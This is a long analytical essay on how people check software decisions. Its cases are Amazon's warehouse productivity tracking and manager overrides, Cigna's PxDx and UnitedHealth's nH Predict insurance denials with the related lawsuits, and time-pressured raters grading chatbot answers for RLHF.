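Most warnings about speed start with scanner data. The main measure is the rate, or the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. The majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, interviewed workers for a highly critical report on Amazon's injury record. Some had to stow as many as 350 items an hour or pick as many as 450 from the shelves. The rate on one packing machine was 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds.

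Warehouse workers have a takt time too, which is the average number of seconds between scans. One man had to average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent in the toilet or waiting for a machine to work again.

A ten-minute stop in nine hours of work raises the average by only about 2%, so Amazon measures inactivity separately. Under the definitions it gave the committee in 2024, "unknown idle time" accrues when someone is logged on but inactive, or is logged out for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. "Time off task" begins once a worker has more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift. In 2020 it began after a gap of five minutes between scans, so figures from different years do not measure the same thing.

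The tracking software records the same gap between scans whether a worker is hiding or the conveyor belt has broken down. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses. Nearly all the interviewees said the tracking often misrepresented what they did. Scanners logged them out without warning. Restocking a station or training a colleague produced no scans, so someone had to enter that work by hand.

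The software can also overrate workers. When one stower had ten copies of a book, he would scan the same copy and shelf ten times and then put all ten away together, which made him look extremely fast. He and a friend also scanned items for each other to hide short breaks. Managers who investigate only what the software flags can correct false accusations, but they will never catch errors like these.

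Every week, Amazon compares each worker's speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5%. It told the committee that this applies only after 160 hours of employment, and that very few people lose their jobs. Under an internal document from 2020, workers could be disciplined only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less. The committee did not know whether that condition still applied.

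Without it, no speed is safe, because even if everybody works a tenth faster, 5% are still the slowest. The expected rate can rise gradually in a similar way. According to PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers*, Amazon set targets in Canada at a level that 75% of workers met or exceeded, and periodically announced new ones. If the slowest quarter speed up or leave, the next target will be higher.

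### What a manager can cancel

The public first learned how this process worked from an employment dispute in Baltimore. A lawyer for Amazon described it in a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, and Lecher's (2019) *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system* made the letter public. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* summarises the steps. The system generated a warning when someone missed productivity targets or was away from their station without explanation. Managers asked about absences each day and could stop the warning if the answer satisfied them. According to the letter, the system automatically dismissed workers after several warnings.

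Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people, and that its lawyer had made a mistake. CBS News reported that about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore, roughly 10% of the workforce, lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 employees had "turned over" for productivity-related reasons, and said that dismissals had been falling there and across North America.

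Even if a person made every final decision, the software determined who had to explain themselves. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021) describes how this worked at JFK8, the Staten Island warehouse. The system counted time off task as the worker's fault unless a manager asked what had happened and entered an excuse, such as a broken machine, by hand.

A manager's decision can also change the figures without changing the outcome. In one case in the Senate report, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time explained that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, but none for the time in the toilet. The worker still received a written warning for the other 34 minutes, although the change would look like an override in a log of corrections.

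Delay makes such explanations harder to check. The committee found two cases in which more than ten days passed between the idle time and the manager's message about discipline. By then a worker may not remember why they stopped, and a manager may not be able to confirm that a belt had jammed. Some workers keep a notebook or run a timer on their watch to have their own evidence.

Personal relationships also affect the result. The system once recorded an hour of work as a break for a worker Cheon and Erickson interviewed. Her managers believed her, and she thought this was because she got on well with them. Another worker said that managers sometimes accepted his explanation and sometimes blamed him for things that weren't his fault. The researchers interviewed no managers, so these accounts cannot show how managers weigh the evidence.

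Managers have less time pressure than content moderators but a stronger interest in the outcome. At a Las Vegas warehouse, about 90 people reported to one area manager, according to the labour judge Eleanor Laws in *Amazon.com Services, LLC and Amber Lacey*. If that manager spent a whole ten-hour shift talking to them, each worker would get less than seven minutes. But managers at JFK8 were told to speak only to the "top offender" for time off task in each department on each shift, which should leave time for a proper conversation.

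The same managers are also responsible for how much their department ships. Junior managers told the Senate committee that they had to find the slowest workers every shift and question them about their rate. When a warehouse missed its daily goals, managers had to explain why to their superiors. One said her bosses would blame poor results on a failure to do these checks. Managers are rewarded for getting people to work faster, but the published documents don't mention any reward for spotting a false accusation.

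Dayana Santos's case shows what review can miss. After months of praise at JFK8, her bus made her late one day, and her manager sent her to a different job. She was offered another assignment after lunch but did not get it, and someone else had taken her station. She accumulated time off task while walking around looking for a new station, and Amazon dismissed her that afternoon. When the company contested her unemployment benefits, a judge sided with her, noting that she had received no warning and that Amazon had not proved she was off task. In June 2021, after The New York Times had asked repeatedly about her case, Amazon announced that it would no longer dismiss anyone for a single bad day.

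### How many warnings managers cancelled

No source gives the share of warnings that managers cancelled. The public figures cover only the notices that workers received. According to the Reuters story printed in The Japan Times, an Amazon lawyer said in court papers that the company issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at JFK8 in the year to April 2020, when about 5,300 people worked there. Gizmodo gives figures for two other warehouses.

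| Warehouse | Notices in a year | Employees | Notices per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | 15,000 | 4,200 | 3.6 |
| Staten Island, New York | 13,000 | 5,300 | 2.5 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | more than 5,000 | 4,800 | 1.0 |

The last column overstates how many notices a typical person received, because turnover was high. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150% a year. If JFK8 was typical, some 13,000 people worked there at some point during the year, for an average of about one notice each. The notices also covered problems other than speed, such as the counting errors for which Bryson received his.

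Even if every notice at JFK8 had begun as a software alert, the total number of notices would not show how often managers cancelled alerts. They would have cancelled 7% of the alerts if there were 14,000, and about two thirds if there were 40,000. Robbinsville may have issued more than three times as many notices per employee as North Haven because its managers were stricter, because its software raised more alerts or because its workers made more mistakes.

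Amazon's record-keeping may help explain the gap. When a manager asks a worker to account for idle time, the company calls it a "seek to understand" conversation. Managers in Las Vegas did not document these conversations. The Senate committee could read about one only because it ended in a written warning that described it. Courts and committees are therefore less likely to learn about conversations that end well for the worker.

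The cancellation rate, like any override rate, would not show whether managers provide a fair check. That depends on how many false warnings they cancel, and how many justified ones. Michael Garrigan was a manager in Phoenix from 2020 to early 2022, when Amazon was struggling to find staff. He said managers joked that write-ups were pointless because "we knew HR was gonna exempt it" (Fortune, 2022). Cancellations at his warehouses must have been very common, but they depended on the shortage of workers and not on whether the warnings were right.

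Amazon suspended warnings for slow work in March 2020, during the pandemic, and an internal team noticed that managers then issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Workers may have behaved worse in those months, but managers may also have found other grounds for warnings they wanted to give.

Managers have some reason to be lenient in doubtful cases. Paul Stroup, who led corporate teams studying Amazon's warehouse workforce, told The New York Times about experiments in which prodding workers did not raise productivity enough to justify the anxiety it caused. If so, Amazon loses little when a manager cancels a justified warning, whereas a false warning can contribute to someone losing their job. Amazon says that less than 1% of its terminations in 2019 were for low rates or time off task. This is hard to reconcile with Baltimore, where the 300 would have made up about 6%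 of everyone who left, assuming the company's usual turnover. But the figures cover different years, and Baltimore may have been unusually strict.

### When managers override staffing software

In 2019, Amazon pointed to its managers to rebut the claim that software was firing people. In some planning papers by 2026, it treated managers' freedom to overrule a different kind of software as a problem. That software, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from quiet areas to busy ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon calls those figures inaccurate and says they came from hypothetical models.

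Business Insider reported in July 2026 that managers kept overriding the recommendations. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) describes that report in detail. Soon after Amazon first tested a version that managers had to obey, one manager asked for it to be switched off at once and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager suspended the enforcement. According to the planning papers, good recommendations were not enough, and fewer manual changes by managers would be one measure of success for 2026. One of the papers, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), reads, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

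Amazon says the premise of the story is wrong. It says it is testing the tools at a small number of US sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. It also says that the quotations came from an early planning document that does not describe the current system, and that the complaints came from a handful of managers in a channel set up to collect criticism. Nothing in these reports suggests that Amazon plans to take away managers' power to cancel a disciplinary warning.

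The managers objected that the software overreacted to brief dips in volume, took people away from urgent work and left packages circulating through the building when they should have been processed the first time. One asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavy man called Henry was far better at catching up on a backlog than a small 67-year-old called Henrietta. The software may well have lacked that information, though a manager who assigns work by age and size could be unfair to Henrietta.

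Managers made some overrides to keep more people in their own area and protect its output. The internal documents describe overstaffing and "hidden hours", which managers created by editing time records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also mentions loopholes that let managers add staff hours. Independently of these documents, a worker had told Cheon and Erickson that managers hid hours because their figures looked worse when the same volume took more labour.

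The same override can be sensible or selfish depending on what is happening elsewhere. Suppose the software assigns five packers to the receiving dock. If packing is quiet for only a few minutes, the manager is right to refuse, because the five would waste time walking across a huge building and back. If the dock is holding up the whole warehouse, keeping them helps the packing department's figures but delays everyone else. The manager can see the packing area but perhaps not the dock, while the software has data on both but may not predict that the lull is about to end. Someone therefore has to compare the results to tell whether frequent overrides reflect good judgement or self-interest.

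One planning paper argued that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, Amazon can't see what would have happened if the manager had followed it. But enforcing every recommendation would prevent Amazon from learning what managers' own judgement would have achieved. Amazon could learn both by enforcing a random half of the recommendations and letting managers decide the rest. It would need to compare late packages, hours worked and injuries across the whole building, because one department's figures can improve at another's expense.

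Counting overrides is a poor substitute for such a test. A manager who never objected would score perfectly, even if the software moved every worker out of the busiest part of the warehouse. Strict enforcement would also leave managers responsible for missed goals when they could not change the staffing.

### Quota laws and the French fine

Several US states have tried to limit warehouse quotas by law. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, forbids quotas that endanger safety or prevent workers from taking meal and toilet breaks. Employers must describe each quota in writing, and workers can ask for three months of their own productivity data. New York enacted a similar law in December 2022, and Minnesota, Oregon and Washington have passed their own. Access to this data could make a manager's check more effective, because a worker accused of idling ten days earlier could point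 to the record. But California's law doesn't require anyone to measure how many warnings are wrong, and it doesn't protect the video reviewers in India and Costa Rica.

Amazon says it has no "fixed quotas", a claim the Senate HELP Committee's majority dismissed as wordplay. The word "fixed" may be accurate, since targets vary by building, job and season. But a worker who can lose their job for being among the slowest 5% has a quota in practice, even though they can't know it in advance. In June 2024 California announced fines of nearly $6 million against Amazon, after the state's labour commissioner found that two warehouses had not given workers written notice of their quotas.

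There is little evidence that the laws change working conditions. Amari, a stower in California, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that managers had stopped regularly reprimanding people for low rates after AB 701 took effect. But Garrigan described a similar relaxation in Arizona, which had no such law, and attributed it to the labour shortage. California's managers may have eased off for the same reason. Amazon's recorded injuries across the US fell from 7.64 per 100 workers in 2021 to 6.54 in 2023, but those figures combine states with and without quota laws. A better test would compare warehouses in California with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law.

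In a decision published in January 2024, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly over three measures taken from workers' scanners. One recorded any pause of ten minutes or more, and another recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes. The third marked an error when someone scanned an item too quickly, less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which can reduce or cancel such a fine.

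The CNIL accepted that managers might need real-time data to run a warehouse and help struggling workers. It objected to such detailed monitoring and to keeping all the data for 31 days. A manager who relies on live data has to ask about a stoppage while the worker still remembers it, which should make false alerts easier to spot. But once a warning is on file, the worker may need the old scanner records to challenge it, which California's law lets workers request.

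## Health insurance: doctors and case managers working to an algorithm's answer

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the case first. Cigna and UnitedHealth Group, two of the largest insurers, have combined that review with software in different ways. Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, at an average of about a second each. Staff at naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, had more time for each patient, but the company expected them to keep nursing-home stays close to the length an algorithm had forecast.

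### How Cigna's software finds a mismatch

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. According to ProPublica, which investigated the case with The Capitol Forum, Cigna handles such claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compares each claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts certain tests and treatments. If the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

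Former employees said these doctors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

A list of this kind will sometimes reject a test that a patient needs for a reason the codes don't capture. A doctor could catch that error by reading the file, but one who sees only the mismatch has nothing to check it against, so the share of these errors caught must be close to zero, however skilled the doctor is.

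### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica examined. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied about 60,000 claims in one month. At the average speed, this would have taken her 20 hours, or roughly an hour per working day.

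A few doctors signed most of the denials. Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, Richard Capek more than 80,000 and Paul Rossi more than 63,000. If the total of 300,000 denials covers the same two months, these three doctors signed well over 80% of them.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully. If they had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have got through 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. Giving every claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months.

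Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had cleared. ProPublica did not report that the directors had a quota or earned more for denying claims. They seem to have worked so quickly mainly because the system let them sign 50 denials at once and gave them nothing to read.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In The Hospitalist's account of a later lawsuit, Cigna describes the technology as a way to verify coding. The company also said the review takes place after treatment, so it never prevents anyone from receiving care. After publication, it complained that the article had described refusals to pay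 as denials of care and had accused doctors of having an incentive to deny claims. ProPublica replied that the article did neither. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

One of Cigna's own presentations casts doubt on the idea that PxDx exists to speed up payment. In 2014 the company considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, for which it was then paying every claim without review. Cigna added the test after officials estimated that doing so would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

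But the presentation also helps Cigna's case, because it shows that nobody had been checking these claims before PxDx, so the system did not replace careful review. The expected saving was about $135 per refused claim, while former executives said that a denial handled by a nurse and a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars to process. A full review of a claim for a cheap test could cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care.

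This is a reasonable argument for letting software check cheap claims, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature is for. The signature adds nothing if the codes are enough to settle a claim, and if they aren't, a doctor can't make up for that in 1.2 seconds. Muney himself said that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". The public programmes Medicare and Medicaid also use software to stop payment of wrongly coded claims, but that software does not reject claims on medical grounds.

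More review time might not have helped van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He persisted, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

### How naviHealth forecasts a nursing-home stay

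The second system operates in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. Patients who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. Medicare pays for this if they need skilled care every day, and the traditional public programme can cover up to 100 days.

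Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long each patient will need to stay. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The software searches a database of six million patients for similar cases and estimates the length of stay and discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it forecast a stay of 17 days.

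As that date approaches, the insurer must decide whether to keep paying. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve further care, but only a physician can deny it. If case managers can't tell whether the patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians.

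Case managers cannot end a patient's cover on their own, which is a sensible safeguard. But they assemble the records and choose whether to argue for more days or recommend a denial, so pressure on them can still lead to more denials.

The safeguard also depends on the physicians reading what they receive. In 2021, staff complained that their recommendations to extend care were being overturned, including in at least two cases where patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

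### When the forecast becomes the quota

In 2022, according to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm forecast. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, the case manager was expected to keep their total under 101.

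A target like this differs from time pressure. A content moderator with 20 seconds per post can still correct an obvious error without penalty, but a case manager who corrects a forecast that is too short moves away from the target, however long they have to read the file. The algorithm's answer has become the quota, as in agreement scoring, though here the score depends on a forecast rather than on anyone's view of the right decision.

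The target also gives case managers a reason to correct forecasts that are too long but leave alone those that are too short, which are the ones that harm patients. When a patient goes home earlier than forecast, the case manager has a few days to spare, and a patient who stays longer than forecast uses them up.

The targets left case managers little room to approve extra days. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days across all of them. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for about 16 more days. Approving those days would exceed both the 1% and the 3% target for a caseload of that size, unless other patients left early.

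Even a case manager who made every decision correctly would often miss the target by chance. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A case manager with 27 patients at a time would see about 48 leave in a month, and would exceed the 1% limit in about 44% of months. The chance of exceeding the limit would still be about 30% over a year, but would fall below 2% across 10,000 patients.

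A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's naviHealth defended the 1% target, saying that it was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If someone missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, and nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. Across the whole company, the measure is a fair way to check whether the forecasts are right on average. For an individual case manager, it mostly measures luck and willingness to follow the forecast, yet the documents included the target in one case manager's goals, and a presentation showed staff how they had done against it each month.

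UnitedHealth also denies that the tool decides coverage. It told STAT that physicians make all adverse decisions based on Medicare's criteria, and denied that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. Even if a physician signs every denial and cites the correct criteria, the target could still affect the cases and recommendations that reach the physician.

The evidence that the target changed decisions comes mainly from a few former employees. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing her goals, including one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case can't show the effect of the target alone. She and two other case managers said most of their requests for extensions failed. Their workload added ordinary time pressure. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour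 week, that leaves an hour per patient, including meetings, records and calls to families.

Several former employees found the forecast helpful and objected only to how managers used it. There are also reasons to limit nursing home stays. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

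The algorithm predicts a patient's stay from how long similar patients stayed, but the insurer has to decide whether this patient still needs daily skilled care. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni pointed out to STAT that patients who are sicker than average will tend to need more days than the algorithm predicts. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in algorithms, added that some past patients left because they could no longer pay. If naviHealth ends stays on the predicted date to meet the target and then adds them to its database, the algorithm will also seem accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

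### What a 90% reversal rate can show

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. In their *Complaint* (2023), they allege that the company deliberately used the 1% target to limit employees' freedom to depart from the forecast. They also say nH Predict has a very high error rate because, according to the AI Incident Database's summary, the company or federal administrative judges reversed more than 90% of the algorithm-based denials that patients appealed. Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* quotes a further allegation that UnitedHealth knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

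If this means 0.2% of denials, patients would appeal 200 out of every 100,000 and win 180. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, we would know whether the denial was right in only those 200 cases. The total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980, depending on how many of the 99,800 unchallenged denials were wrong. Each row below would produce the same 90% reversal rate.

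| Share of the 100,000 denials that are wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where wrongly denied patients are no more likely to appeal than rightly denied ones. That is as implausible here as it is for social media posts. But the first row requires wrongly denied patients to be about 170 times as likely to appeal, which also seems high. The true error rate is probably between the two, and the appeals can't narrow it much further.

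The 0.2% figure is doubtful. If it is a share of all policyholders, most of whom never had a claim denied, a larger share of denied patients must have appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, gives better-documented figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so at least 9.6% of all refusals, or some 300,000, were overturned. This is a much more useful minimum than 0.18%, although it covers every kind of care, not just nursing homes.

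A high reversal rate shows that UnitedHealth's physicians let through denials that were overturned when someone reviewed them again. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, since an appeal may bring in new records or the patient may have got worse. The reversal rate also doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy, because the forecast, the case manager and the physician all contributed to the denial, and the appeals leave out every case in which a person corrected a bad forecast before it led to a denial.

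A blind audit of randomly chosen denials, whether or not anyone had appealed, could show how many are wrong. If independent clinicians disagreed with 120 out of 400, the error rate would be 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Adding a sample of approved stays would show how often case managers approved needed care beyond a forecast that was too short, and how often the insurer paid for care the patient did not need.

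Auditing 400 PxDx denials at ten minutes per file would take 67 hours, less time than Cigna's doctors spent signing all 300,000.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The most important ruling against Cigna so far came in March 2025, in a California case brought by members of its health plans. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

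At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Drozd therefore ruled on what the plan would require if PxDx worked as the plaintiffs described, without finding that it worked that way. The figure of 1.2 seconds, which he mentioned as a reason doctors could not oversee the algorithm, is still an allegation.

Drozd did consider evidence on one point, whether PxDx had reviewed the plaintiffs' claims. Cigna said that every PxDx denial produced a particular kind of letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had not received one. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so he concluded that PxDx had not reviewed those three plaintiffs' claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms that entitled them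 to payment, but he allowed them to try again.

A third member of the original group, Abdulhussein Abbas, stayed in the case until August 2026. He left under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed later that month. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other customers and keeping the trial date of 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

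Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims in the UnitedHealth case because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In September 2025, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to split the case that way in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The case may therefore uncover a broader range of evidence.

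Elkins went further in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). In March 2026 she ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the case managers and physicians who made recommendations about this kind of care. The company also had to produce its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict, but not the source code or the data behind the algorithm. She said she was not deciding whether the company uses nH Predict to determine coverage.

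Her order cites a Senate staff report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' case but doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time. The employment records could support a better test. If the target affected decisions, more stays among equally ill patients should have ended on or just before the forecast date after naviHealth tightened the target from 3% to 1%.

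InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth received an extension to 29 April to produce the documents. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. The case was still pending when Potter reviewed it at the end of September, and Humana, another naviHealth client, faced a similar lawsuit.

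### What the law asks of the clinician

Medicare patients have had a right to individual assessment for decades. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about physical therapy in nursing homes, a federal judge ruled that Medicare's contractors could not use unauthorised blanket rules to deny claims that might otherwise be valid. In 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, applied the same principle to software, telling Medicare Advantage insurers that from 2024 they must judge medical necessity by each person's circumstances and not by an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

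State rules cover many private plans. The California law at issue in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd observed that insurers in the state therefore can't offer a cheaper policy in which software makes that decision. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying.

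As the court and the regulators describe them, none of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Drozd thought 1.2 seconds would be too short for real oversight but did not say how long would be enough. Cervical screening has had a daily limit on slides since the 1988 law, so a numerical rule is possible in principle, though insurance claims vary far more than slides do.

With a minimum review time of one minute per claim, 60,000 denials under PxDx would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six doctors working full-time for a month. Cigna would have had to hire more doctors or pay more claims. The same minimum would do little for naviHealth's patients, because a case manager could spend an hour on a file, conclude that the patient needs another week and still miss the target. To remove that pressure, a regulator would have to stop insurers from grading staff by how closely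 they match the forecast. CMS's statements to STAT deal with the grounds for ending a patient's care and do not mention staff targets.

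## AI development: raters on timers and engineers approving agents' work

AI companies also rely on people to check their models, both during development and after release. Raters grade a chatbot's answers, often against a timer. Engineers approve the commands and code of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. No manager has to give the engineers a quota, because the agents keep producing work that waits for approval.

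### How a grade trains a chatbot

A rater typically sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company collects thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second program, the reward model. This program gives each answer a score, r, that should predict what raters prefer:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

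If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the reward model scores A about one point higher. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. The scores reflect which answers are true only to the extent that raters' choices do. Raters' mistakes can spread to answers that no rater sees, just as moderators' mistakes can spread when their decisions train classifiers.

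### Minutes per answer

The best-documented time limits are those for Google's contractors. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, describes documents in which raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Bard, then Google's chatbot. Six raters said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex. They assessed answers on subjects from state laws to medication doses without specific expertise in them.

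The guidelines told raters to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search". Raters did not need a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. One example answer dated the Michael Jackson film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines called this error minor.

Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone, but the guidelines also asked raters to make sure answers contained no inaccurate information, which takes longer. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, warned the US Congress that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Bloomberg that an AI flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond.

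Two years later, The Guardian interviewed ten current and former raters at another Google contractor, GlobalLogic. Casilli, whom the article quotes, reproduces it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 within months, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Reading two such responses at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so the time left to check and rate them fell by more than half, from 26 minutes to 11. If checking a claim takes two minutes, she could check at most 13 claims before the change and 5 after it.

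Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who worked on a Google shopping search product, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she said, a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". Her tasks included entering details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told The Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

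Similar limits exist at other contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. 69% of the workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

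Some raters also earn less per hour if they take longer. A worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, a typical Telus rate in the survey, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns $7 an hour.

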